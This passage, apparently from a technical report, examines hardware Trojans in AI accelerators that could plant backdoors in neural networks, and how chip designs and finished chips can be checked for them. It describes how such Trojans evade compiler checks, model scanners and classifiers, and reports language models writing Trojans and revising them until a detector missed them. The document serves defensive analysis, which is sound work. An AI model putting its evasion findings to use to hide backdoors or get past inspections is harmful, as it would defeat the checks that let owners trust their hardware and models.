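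Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that a defence would need to verify the finished silicon and monitor the model's internal behaviour during use (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*). The published experiments cover only image classifiers, but he expects the method to work for language models on custom accelerators too, and his group is developing such attacks.

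### A compiler that adds the Trojan

Anyone who controls the software that generates a chip's circuitry can add a Trojan without altering the model or interfering at the factory. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrated this with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained neural network into an accelerator for an FPGA. The attacker could be a rogue employee or someone who has tampered with part of the build software. Unlike the earlier attacks, this one requires no knowledge of the trained model or its data.

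The altered compiler adds a counter to the circuit for the network's last layer, along with logic that changes the class scores. The Trojan acts either on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onward. Ahmed and colleagues combined these two modes with three ways of changing the scores and ran the resulting six accelerators on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board.

The most damaging version forced every answer from the fifth image onwards into one class. It reduced accuracy from the unaltered accelerators' 93% or so on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10 to about 10% on both, which is the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. The mildest version lowered the score of one class on every fifth image, and reduced accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The accelerators ran at nearly normal speed in all cases.

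FINN's built-in check, which compares the generated circuit with the original model, missed all six Trojans. The check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the Trojan's counter never reached five. Five inputs in a row would have activated the Trojan, though Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a higher number. Tests before training could miss such Trojans too. Restarting the machines between tests may reset a counter, and a three-day test can't rule out a Trojan that takes three weeks to activate.

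Ahmed and colleagues tried no other detection method, so their result shows a gap in one compiler's checks, but not that the Trojan is hard to find. Tools that search design code might well notice it. The Trojan also increased the use of the FPGA's basic logic units by up to 6.7%, far more than the Xilinx Trojan did. A design team could look for such an increase by generating the same accelerator with a separately obtained copy of the compiler on another computer, but the buyer of a finished GPU can't.

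All of these targets are tiny compared with language models. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six more Trojans, which gradually reduced the accuracy of an image classifier on an FPGA to as low as 15.2%. The classifier, LeNet-5, has tens of thousands of weights. Ahmed and colleagues cite recent work in which Trojans in accelerators for transformers also caused severe losses of accuracy, so the transformer architecture itself does not protect against such attacks.

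### Why training is a different target

The attacks of Clements and Lao, Warnecke and colleagues, and *HAMLOCK* all start from a finished model. The attacker studies its weights and works out a small change that will have the desired effect. In a training run from scratch, the weights start random and change at every step, so nobody can know their final values when the factory makes the chip, or even when the run begins. Replacement weights that create a backdoor at one point in training may do nothing useful a few thousand steps later, because the neurons around them have taken on different roles.

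This protection is weaker for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that the attacker may already have and often changes it only slightly. Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned three models for 20 passes through new data and found that the backdoor still had a high success rate. The *HAMLOCK* attack also survived fine-tuning. In both cases, the fine-tuning took place without a Trojan, which was meant to act only during inference. These results show that a backdoor designed for one version of a model can work on a slightly different version, but not that a Trojan could create a backdoor while the weights are changing.

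The attacker also has to know where to interfere. FINN builds a separate circuit for each layer, so the final scores always pass through the same place, but a GPU uses the same circuits for every layer and for both the forward and the backward pass. The Xilinx accelerator also shares its circuits between layers, and its Trojan depended on the finished model's weights occupying the same places in memory every time. Warnecke and colleagues note that shuffling the weights would stop the Trojan from working but would not reveal it. In training, the arrangement of the data depends on the software version, the size of the model and how the developer divides the model among the chips, all of which the owner controls and can change between runs.

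In training, unlike inference, errors also feed back into the weights. If every chip made the same constant error, the model would probably adapt to it and perform slightly better on the altered chips than on clean ones. The owner could check for this early in the run by comparing a saved copy's loss on these chips with its loss on another make of accelerator. Rare errors would leave a much smaller difference, perhaps too small to measure.

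Model scanners failed against *HAMLOCK* because half of the backdoor was in the chip and the scanners examined only the model. Someone who tampers with training usually wants the effect to last after the model leaves the cluster, so the whole backdoor has to be in the weights. An inspector can then at least examine the complete backdoor, although existing tools may still miss it, as they did with AiSpy. The scanners' failure against split attacks matters more if the owner later uses the same machines to test the model or serve customers. Testing the finished model on different hardware as well would guard against such attacks.

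FINN-Tro's counter carries over to training most easily because counting requires no knowledge of the model. A Trojan designed without knowledge of the model could damage a training run, but it could not teach the model a particular hidden behaviour. To do that, the attacker would need information about the run while it is in progress and a way to get it to the chip. The Xilinx attack similarly required access after delivery. Such a programmable Trojan stays inactive until someone loads data into it, so no test of the chip's calculations before training would find it, however long the test lasted. The owner can still restrict and record who loads firmware or sends commands to the accelerators after installation.

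## Checking chip designs before manufacture

A Trojan inserted at the design stage has its circuitry in the design code, so someone reading the code may be able to find it even if nobody has programmed it yet. Removing it is also cheap at this stage, because the design team can delete the extra lines before any chips are made.

### Simulation and rarely used logic

Every chip company simulates its designs by running the design code in software, feeding it inputs, and comparing the outputs with those the specification requires. Simulation finds a Trojan only if one of the inputs activates it. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) cites an activation probability of about 6.4 × 10⁻²³ for the most elaborate Trojans. If that were the chance on each clock cycle, a finished chip running on random data at a billion cycles a second would take about half a million years, on average,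 to activate the Trojan, and a simulation would take far longer.

Some test tools focus on wires that almost never change from their usual value, since an attacker would probably build a trigger from these. The tools find them by simulating the design and recording how often each wire carries a 0 or a 1. One such tool, MERO, generates inputs that set every rare wire to its unusual value several times, which could also activate an unknown trigger. But a trigger may need several rare values at the same moment, and a design with 1,000 rare wires has about 41 billion possible sets of four, too many to test them all.

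Other tools search the design for suspicious logic without having to activate it. FANCI flags wires that have little influence on the outputs, and VeriTrust flags logic that the design team's own tests never used. A person must then decide what the flagged logic is for, and legitimate designs contain plenty of it, such as circuits for debugging or for recovering from rare errors. Faruque and colleagues note that a later project, DeTrust, showed that a carefully built Trojan can evade both tools.

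### Formal proof and information flow

Formal verification tries to prove that a design has a given property for every possible input. An engineer writes down the property, for example that a program without special privileges can never write to a certain register. A proving program then confirms the property, finds a sequence of inputs that breaks it, or runs out of time or memory. If a Trojan can violate the property, a complete proof is impossible, however rare the trigger is. Simulation cannot guarantee that it will expose such a Trojan.

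Proving properties of a chip design is difficult because a circuit with *n* bits of storage can be in 2ⁿ states. A circuit for AES-128 encryption handles a 128-bit block of data and a 128-bit key, and these alone can take 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of values. Proof software analyzes large groups of states at once, but the work can still exceed what any computer can handle, a problem known as state explosion. Engineers therefore prove properties of one module at a time, or only for a limited number of clock cycles after a reset. A proof that covers the first thousand cycles does not rule out a Trojan that a counter triggers after a million.

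A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, and nobody knows how to write "this design contains no Trojan" as a property. For an accelerator, a useful property would be that each multiplication circuit always returns the correctly rounded product. Proving this would rule out a payload inside the multiplication circuits, but not one that changes the numbers on their way from memory to those circuits, as the Trojan in the Xilinx accelerator did.

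One kind of formal proof, equivalence checking, works well on large designs. It proves that a netlist does the same thing as the design code it came from, and it can handle millions of gates because it compares the two in small matching pieces. It would catch design software that adds a Trojan while generating the netlist, much as the altered FINN compiler added one to its accelerators. It can't find a Trojan that was already in the design code, because both versions would contain it.

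Information-flow tracking labels sensitive data, such as an encryption key, and follows the label through the logic to see where the data could end up. In a comparison compiled by Faruque and colleagues, one such method found every Trojan in its tests but took almost five minutes per design, while most of the other methods with a reported time took a few seconds or less. The engineer has to state which data is secret and where it may go, and there are always exceptions. For example, the tool has to permit the flow from a key to the message it encrypts, and a Trojan could use a permitted flow to leak secret data.

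An accelerator normally moves weights through its memory, matrix circuits and links to other chips, so a rule against leaking them would need many exceptions. Labelling data that enters the chip from outside may be more useful. A proof that nothing from the debugging and management connections can affect the matrix circuits would rule out one way of programming a Trojan after delivery. An attacker could still program it through values hidden in the ordinary data that the chip receives.

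### Classifiers that read circuits

A classifier learns from labelled examples what Trojans tend to look like, then flags similar parts of new designs. It doesn't need a property to prove or an input that activates the Trojan. Some classifiers use measurements of a region of the netlist, such as how many gates feed into it, how many storage cells are nearby and how far it is from the chip's inputs. Others treat the whole design as a graph of connected parts. Most of the labelled examples come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans.

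Published detection scores are high. GNN4TJ, a graph-based classifier from 2021, reportedly found 97% of Trojans, and 92% of its alarms were correct. But many Trust-Hub circuits are variations on a few originals. If versions of the same circuit appear in both the training and test examples, a classifier can score well by recognising the circuit. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tested this on 16 netlists, and two common types of classifier did worse when training excluded every version of the test circuit. A chip maker's new design resembles that harder test, because the classifier wasn't trained on it. *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection* reports that classifiers based on circuit measurements are also sensitive to even minor changes in the test circuits.

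### Language models that read design code

Engineers write design code in languages such as Verilog, which resemble ordinary programming languages, so a general-purpose language model can read it without special training. Faruque and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 14 designs, each containing one Trojan. They made the designs by adding Trojans to three clean modules: a controller for SRAM memory (52 lines of code), a UART, which sends and receives data one bit at a time (430 lines), and an AES-128 encryption circuit (768 lines). The models also received a list of typical signs of Trojans.

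The researchers then used a language model to disguise the same designs by replacing meaningful variable names with arbitrary letters, adding redundant logic and rearranging the code, all without changing what the circuits did. They wanted to test whether the models understood the code or merely recognised familiar examples.

| Model | Trojans found, original code | False alarms | Trojans found, disguised code | False alarms |
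|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 of 14 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 of 14 | 0 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 14 of 14 | 4 | 12 of 14 | 6 |

GPT-4o and Llama each missed two Trojans, all of them designed to leak information. The models were also poor at locating the malicious code. In the disguised designs, only 20% to 33% of the lines they identified as payload belonged to it, although they did much better with triggers. An engineer would still have to read the whole module to understand why it was flagged.

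Gemini's perfect score does not show that it would catch every Trojan, since a detector that finds 81% of Trojans would still find all of a random 14 about one time in twenty. More importantly, every file contained a Trojan, so the test could not measure how often the models flag a clean design. Llama's results are not encouraging, since a third of its alarms on the disguised code were false.

PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, also uses general-purpose language models to read Verilog, and it explains each alarm in plain language. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, it reached up to 97% accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with DeepSeek-V2, a model that anyone can download. The tests used Trust-Hub circuits and the ISCAS circuits of 1985 and 1989, which hardware researchers have shared for decades. The models'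 training data may have included some of these circuits. Faruque and colleagues reduced this risk by using designs published after their models' training data ended.

The 97% figure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, so some of the wrong answers may have been false alarms rather than missed Trojans. TechRadar treats it as a detection rate and warns that 3% of Trojans would get through. PEARL also cannot find changes made during manufacturing, because they are not in the Verilog code, yet the article describes Trojans as changes of this kind.

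### Attackers who test against the detector

All these scores come from tests on Trojans that nobody had modified to evade the detector. An attacker could run the published tools on a Trojan and change the Trojan until the tools missed it.

*ATTRITION* measured how much adapting Trojans helps them evade test inputs aimed at rare wires. It assumes the attacker is at the foundry, where changes to the chip can't be found by checking the design code, but design teams can use the same kinds of inputs in simulation. It compared 100 randomly built Trojans with 100 adapted ones in each of eight circuits. TARMAC, the best of the input generators, activated about 85% of the random Trojans but only 24% of the adapted ones. Even with the inputs from all the methods combined, 64% of the adapted Trojans escaped, compared with 14% of the random ones.

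*ATTRITION* reports in its abstract a 47-fold improvement over random Trojans at escaping detection. That figure is an average of ratios across circuits, and it is so large because almost no random Trojans escaped in some of them. Against TARMAC, the average escape rate was 14% for random Trojans and 75% for *ATTRITION*'s, about five times as high. Even this smaller difference makes the defenders' published scores a poor guide to how well their methods would work against a competent attacker.

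Classifiers that read design code have the same weakness. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested GNN4TJ, which had been trained on only 23 public designs, on 14 Trojans that language models had written for SRAM, UART and AES modules. The Trojans were generated with the same tool as the designs in *TrojanWhisper*. GNN4TJ detected none of them and timed out on all five AES designs. The researchers then built an improved version and trained it on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones.

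The improved version found seven of the 14 Trojans. Sreekumar and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 60%, but that figure excludes the four Trojans that make a circuit produce wrong results. The improved version found only one of those four, which are probably the ones that matter most in training.

In a further test, four language models wrote new Trojans and revised them up to three times after learning that the improved detector had found them. The share that escaped detection rose from 12.5% before any revision to 36% after the third. The researchers conclude that the detection rate was 64%, but that figure includes the roughly 40% of attempts that ended in code that did not compile or failed its functional tests. About three in five of the working Trojans escaped. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful of the four models, made 16 attempts, of which 11 escaped, one was caught and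 four ended in faulty code.

Better language models would probably also find more Trojans than the 2024 models in *TrojanWhisper* did. But the attacker can try again after each failure, while the design team does not learn which Trojans it missed. A vendor can reduce the attacker's advantage by keeping its detector private or training the detector on the vendor's own unpublished designs.

A private detector could itself contain a backdoor if someone else trains it. Pan and Mishra, in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, put a backdoor into a netlist classifier. The clean classifier was 98.5% accurate on 50 Trust-Hub netlists. The backdoored version was almost as accurate on ordinary circuits but misjudged every circuit that contained a particular harmless-looking change of fewer than 25 gates. STRIP, which is meant to detect triggered inputs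 and also missed AiSpy's warped images, did not reveal the backdoor. The attacker must control both the classifier's training and part of the chip design, so a vendor could protect itself by training its own classifier or comparing two from unrelated sources.

### Three hundred false alarms

Even without an adaptive attacker, a rare Trojan is hard to find among many clean modules. Suppose a chip design has 10,000 modules, one of which contains a Trojan, and a detector finds 97% of Trojans but also flags 3% of clean modules. On average it will flag 9,999 × 0.03 ≈ 300 clean modules and 0.97 infected ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is

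0.97 / (0.97 + 300) ≈ 0.3%,

or about one in 310. If the design contains no Trojan at all, the team still gets 300 alarms.

To reduce the false alarms to about one, the detector could flag at most one clean module in 10,000. Demonstrating this rate would require testing the detector on about 30,000 clean modules without a false alarm. A large chip maker may have that many in its archive, but the public collections are far too small.

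A company that employs hundreds of engineers on a chip could plausibly review three hundred alarms. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, reviewing only the modules that both flagged would cut the false alarms to nine and still catch 94% of Trojans. But two detectors trained on the same public examples will probably flag many of the same unusual but harmless modules. An engineer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a Trojan that looks like a forgotten debugging feature.

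### Small circuits and large chips

The eight circuits in *ATTRITION* have between about 1,800 and 193,000 gates, and the largest module in *TrojanWhisper* has 768 lines of code. Modern systems-on-chip are much larger, with tens to hundreds of millions of standard cells and tens of billions of transistors, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025). A data-centre accelerator is at least as large. The largest circuit in *ATTRITION*, a satellite-navigation module, has about 0.2% as many gates as a chip with 100 million cells.

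Public test circuits are small partly because companies keep their large designs secret. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of public design code as a major obstacle to training language models for this field. Some researchers have begun to test on larger designs. The detector in *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) processed eleven industrial-style netlists, the largest with 9.87 million nodes, and its developers believe it is the first to handle designs of several million gates. A design of that size would still cover only part of an accelerator, and a detector can process a whole netlist without finding the Trojans in it.

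An AI accelerator is somewhat easier to check than its size suggests. Most of its logic consists of many copies of the same few circuits, so the design code is much shorter than the number of gates implies. A team can check the code for one matrix circuit thoroughly, then confirm that all the copies in the netlist match it and treat any that differ as suspicious.

Faruque and colleagues suggest dividing large designs into modules to fit them into a language model's limited input, but a Trojan's trigger can depend on several modules at once. One Trojan in *ATTRITION* took its four trigger wires from a processor's control unit, its system bus and the circuit that fetches instructions. Checking these parts separately would reveal an extra connection or two in each, but never the complete trigger.

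### What a buyer can ask the vendor for

When an organization buys an accelerator, all of these checks are the vendor's job, because the vendor has the design, the specification, engineers who can explain unusual logic, and the authority to change it. Buyers can only ask for evidence, and they have to ask before placing a large order because designing a chip takes years.

A statement that the vendor has "verified" the design is worth little, since all chip makers verify that their products work. A buyer could ask more specific questions:

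- Which blocks came from other companies, and could the vendor read their code?
- Which security properties did the vendor prove, for which modules, and for how many clock cycles?
- How much logic did the simulations never use, and who reviewed it?
- Did equivalence checking cover the final netlist, including any late corrections?
- Who could change the design code, and did a second engineer approve each change?

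A blind test would provide the most informative evidence. An independent team would add harmless imitation Trojans to a copy of the real design, and the vendor's reviewers would search for them without knowing how many there were or where. This would measure the detection and false-alarm rates on the chip the buyer wants, rather than on a 768-line encryption module. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* describes software that generates such imitations for large netlists, so the test need not rely on small public circuits. The team should also write some by hand, because a detector may learn to recognise the software's patterns.

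None of this evidence helps much if the vendor is the attacker, because the vendor could show the buyer a clean design and manufacture another. A large customer or a government might persuade the vendor to let an outside laboratory inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory should then record cryptographic hashes of the code and of the layout generated from it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the vendor sends the foundry a layout with a different hash, the laboratory's findings may not apply to the chips. A matching hash shows that the foundry received the same layout, but not that it followed that layout when making the chips.

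## Comparing finished chips with their layout under an electron microscope

The most direct way to find out whether a foundry followed a layout is to open a finished chip and compare electron microscope images of it with the layout. In the conference talk *Unlocking Hardware Security*, Walendy, e7p and Becker describe such comparisons as relatively well known in the chip industry but poorly documented in public. Most of the public evidence comes from their research group in Bochum, Germany, which tried the method on four chips, and from a later study of the group's images.

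### From a chip to a list of suspicious cells

A chip's standard cells lie beneath a stack of metal wiring, so an inspector has to strip off the wiring layer by layer to see them from above. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues instead milled and etched away the silicon underneath the transistors and photographed the cells from below with a scanning electron microscope.

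Software stitched the microscope's several thousand small pictures into one large image per chip. Small stitching errors made the rectangular chip look slightly trapezoidal, so the researchers had to correct the perspective before the image fitted the layout. Their program then read the name and position of every cell from the layout file and cut each cell's matching rectangle out of the image.

The program ran two checks on these rectangles. The first looked for extra logic that an attacker could have put in place of filler cells, which fill the gaps between logic cells and compute nothing. Logic cells contain vias, small vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, so the program flagged every supposed filler cell that had vias. The second check used one example of each type of logic cell as a reference and flagged any cell that had the same name but looked different. Where two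 types looked much alike, the program compared only their vias.

### Forty changes in four chips

Moos already had four finished chips that he had designed during his doctoral research. Instead of having a factory make chips with Trojans, he altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). For the comparison, this works as well as altering the chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

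Each file had ten changes at random positions. In four places, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed filler, and in the other six it had a different logic cell from the one in the file. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

| Process | Cells | Imaging time | Added cells found | False alarms | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
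| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were among the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Six cells are too few to give a reliable detection rate, since finding three of them is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 88%.

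The program also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them because of dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. Someone has to check each alarm, but if each check took a minute, the 360 false alarms on the 28 nm chip would take only six hours. The detection programs ran for two to five hours per chip.

Even a 50% detection rate per cell would be enough to catch many Trojans, because the inspector needs to find only one changed cell. A Trojan made of ten replaced cells would escape about one time in a thousand if the misses were independent. That calculation fails if the attacker chooses replacements that look like the originals.

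### Opposite logic, identical appearance

The Bochum team expected better microscopes, a clean room and improved software to raise the detection rate at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the images to find out whether the problem was picture quality or whether some cells look the same.

They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To remove noise, they aligned 50 pictures of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then scored pairs of cell types by the share of vias that matched, so two types with 12 of 16 vias matching scored 0.75. They considered only pairs with different functions and the same width, since an attacker could swap cells of the same width without moving anything else.

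Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average similarity score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.50 at 28 nm. But the 28 nm library had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. The closest pairs in the 65 nm library scored 0.97.

Nearly all of these lookalikes have opposite functions. An inverter changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they agree. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs *invisible inversions*. A sharper picture from the same side would not distinguish two cells with the same via pattern. The researchers also expect little help from photographing the lowest metal layer from above, because these cells' contacts are in the same places.

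Their method found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three that the first team had missed. The existing pictures contained enough information to find those three, so the earlier software was at fault. Moos had placed his changes at random and had not looked for replacements that looked identical to the original cells.

False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the program mistook bright blemishes for vias. Dorschel and colleagues state that their method reduced false alarms in three of the four processes, but their figures show that false alarms fell in only two. They recommend using both methods together because the two make different mistakes.

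### A processor that grants every request

To show what an invisible inversion could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor. Like other processors, Ibex checks whether a program has permission to use protected memory and settings. The researchers exchanged two inverters and buffers in a 28 nm version and three XOR and XNOR cells in a 65 nm version. The check then always passed, so any program could read secret keys or change the firmware. The exchanged cells fitted the existing wiring exactly.

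They simulated the finished layouts without manufacturing the processors, and relied on the Bochum images to show what the cells would look like. The argument that the swaps are invisible is also weaker at 65 nm, where no pair of cells is completely identical. On the hardest pairs at that size, their method missed about half of the swaps. If the misses were independent, all three changed cells would escape detection about one time in eight. In the other cases, an inspector would still have to pick out the detected changes from thousands of false alarms.

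The altered processor has no trigger, so it always grants forbidden requests, and a test program that makes such a request would expose it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that adding a trigger would require replacing significantly more cells. In an accelerator's matrix circuits, an inverted signal would usually corrupt ordinary calculations and be noticed at once. Invisible inversions are better suited to logic that ordinary work seldom uses, such as the permission checks in an accelerator's small control processors.

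The design team can avoid this problem by telling its software not to use any cell that looks identical under the microscope to one with a different function. An attacker at the foundry can still insert such a cell, but it will no longer look like the one it replaces. For the 28 nm library, this meant excluding nine cell types, each in eight variants. The processor became 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power, and its timing worsened by 0.047%.

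These overheads were measured on a small processor that runs at 50 MHz. An accelerator's clock runs more than twenty times faster, which leaves less timing slack for substitute cells, so its maker should measure them again. A buyer can ask whether the maker has checked its cell library for lookalikes, but only the maker can exclude them. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to guarantee that no two cell types in a library share a via pattern.

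### Changes that leave every shape intact

Instead of substituting cells, an attacker at the foundry could change the doping, the small amounts of other elements that give each region of a transistor its electrical properties. This can permanently fix a transistor's output at 0 or 1 without changing the wiring or the shapes of the cells.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* describes an attack of this kind on a random number generator. The attack reduced the number of possible outputs from 2¹²⁸ to 2³², about four billion, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The output still passed statistical tests of randomness, and the generator passed its built-in self-test. In a training cluster, a generator like this might produce the keys that protect stored weights.

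To find such a change, an inspector has to examine the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, and good images of it cost about 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues cite work from 2014 that made differences in doping visible in an electron microscope, so Huang (2023) overstates the problem in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* by calling doping changes invisible to electron microscopes and X-rays. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain.

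### How many chips to destroy

Electron microscopy destroys the chips it examines, so an owner can only inspect a sample. If a share *p* of the chips is altered, the probability that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1% of chips are altered, the owner would have to destroy 299 to be 95% sure of including at least one altered chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about $9 million worth of accelerators. If 0.1% are altered, the number rises to 2,995. If only one chip in a delivery of 10,000 is altered, the owner would have to destroy 9,500 to have the same chance of including it. These figures assume that the microscope examination detects every altered chip in the sample. If it detects only half, the sample for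 the 1% case grows to 598.

If someone has altered the factory's masks, every chip printed from them has the change, so inspecting one chip is enough. The chip maker can even use one that failed its electrical tests. A second chip helps to sort out false alarms, because dust falls in different places on different chips, whereas a mask change appears at the same cell on both. Inspecting more chips adds little if the altered cell is an invisible inversion, because the inspector will miss it on every chip.

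An attacker at the foundry would probably find it hard to alter only 1% of a cluster's chips, because that would take a separate set of masks and control over which chips go to which customer. Someone who swaps finished chips in a warehouse can more easily limit the attack to a few. Destructive inspection is therefore a reasonable way to check the masks but a poor way to check individual deliveries. The result applies only to chips made with the same masks, so the inspector should repeat the comparison whenever the maker revises the chip or moves production.

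### What the owner would need

The comparison requires the layout, which a cluster owner normally does not have. But the Bochum program used only the name, position and size of each cell, and the team published design files reduced in this way with its images. A chip maker could give an outside laboratory a similar list without sharing the full wiring. The list would still reveal a good deal about the design, so the maker would probably insist on confidentiality.

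Checking only the cells, in a picture taken from below, will probably miss a wire rerouted in the metal layers above, because rerouting leaves the cells unchanged. To check the wiring, the laboratory needs the full layout and has to photograph each metal layer in turn. An owner with no layout can only compare chips with each other, which would miss a change in the mask.

Large chips also take a long time to photograph. Imaging the inspected area of the 28 nm chip, just under one square millimetre, took 36 hours. A large accelerator die covers about 800 square millimetres. At the same pace, one microscope would take nearly three and a half years to photograph it, and ten would take about four months. Microscopes designed for chip imaging may well be faster, but newer chips have finer details, which require more pixels for the same area.

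There would also be more false alarms. At the 28 nm chip's rate, an accelerator with 100 million cells would produce about 24,500. If false alarms on different chips were independent, only about six would recur at the same cells on a second chip, but more would recur in practice because some types of cell are harder to recognise than others. A laboratory could save time by photographing only the control and security logic, but it would miss any Trojan elsewhere.

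Current accelerators are made on processes that foundries label 3 to 5 nanometres, several generations beyond 28 nm. The label is not the size of any particular feature, and Senn (2024), in *New X-ray world record*, puts the resolution of scanning electron microscopes at a few nanometres, enough for the tiny transistors and wires of modern chips. Telling cells apart may be the greater difficulty. Dorschel and colleagues predict that smaller processes will have more lookalike cells, because tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns. This remains a hypothesis, since they base it on a single 28 nm library and the three older libraries show no steady trend.

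Researchers have already studied Trojan insertion on newer processes. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three experts who inserted Trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The contest used only design files, so it showed that there is room for a Trojan at 7 nm but did not test whether a microscope would find one.

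### X-rays

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show the wiring and the transistors together in three dimensions. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland use a method called ptychography because no X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show these structures. A beam scans overlapping spots on the chip, and a computer reconstructs the image from the way the chip scatters the X-rays.

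Early versions of the X-ray method required cutting a small piece from the chip, so the preparation was destructive even though the X-rays were not. Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a tilted arrangement that accepts a whole chip. It resolved all the layers of a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nanometres, but only within a circle 40 micrometres across. Covering an 800-square-millimetre die would take about 640,000 such circles, or more than 70 years at an hour each. A wider view, 300 micrometres on each side, had a resolution of only 500 nanometres. The researchers also had to polish the silicon down to 20 micrometres, according to an article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis. A cluster owner could hardly put a chip back into use after that.

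In 2024, the institute reached a resolution of 4 nanometres. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data for the image took 40 hours, and that an upgrade of the institute's synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour.

*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022), written by two of the method's developers, was published under the claim that no hardware Trojan can hide from this form of X-ray imaging. However, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which Levi and Aeppli co-authored, states that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection and proposes speeding them up by exploiting the regular structure of chips.

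With a smaller instrument, the owner would at least not have to send chips to a synchrotron. Huang points out that a courier could tamper with them on the way back. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) used a tabletop instrument to reconstruct part of a circuit without cutting it out (*A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*). But the circuit was made with a 130 nm process, and they had to deposit a layer of platinum on it to generate the X-rays.

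### Infrared light

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Huang used this to photograph chips through the back with infrared lamps and lightly modified digital cameras. The method works on chips already mounted on a board if the back of the silicon is uncovered. Each exposure takes only a few seconds.

The pictures are far too coarse to show individual cells, because one pixel covers more than a micrometre and a typical logic cell in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. Larger structures are clear enough that Huang could count memory blocks and recognise the circuits that connect a chip to the outside. He proposes combining such pictures with a self-test whose right answers a Trojan could fake only with extra circuitry large enough to see. The proposal rests on a calculation rather than an experiment, and the chip's designer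 would have to build in the test.

Even without a layout, an owner could use infrared pictures to look for chips that differ from the rest of a delivery. The pictures might reveal a counterfeit, a substituted die or an unannounced revision, but not a Trojan of a few cells. Each exposure is short, but someone would have to remove the accelerator's cooler first and refit it afterwards. Doing this to thousands of working accelerators would risk damaging some, so most owners would probably photograph a sample before installation.

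## Testing delivered chips without their design

A buyer who doesn't have a chip's layout, and doesn't want to destroy expensive accelerators to inspect them under a microscope, can test the chip from outside. In functional testing, the buyer gives the chip inputs and checks its outputs. In side-channel measurement, the buyer records physical effects of the chip's operation, such as its current draw, signal delays and electromagnetic emissions, and looks for signs of extra circuitry.

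### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Like simulation, functional testing finds a Trojan only if some input activates the trigger. Suppose a trigger requires *k* particular bits to have particular values, and each test sets those bits at random. One test then activates the Trojan with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the probability that at least one of *n* tests does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ,

which is roughly *n*/2ᵏ as long as the result is small. At a billion tests a second, one chip runs about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ tests in 30 days. The last column of the table shows the chance of success if 10,000 chips with the same Trojan share the work, each with different inputs.

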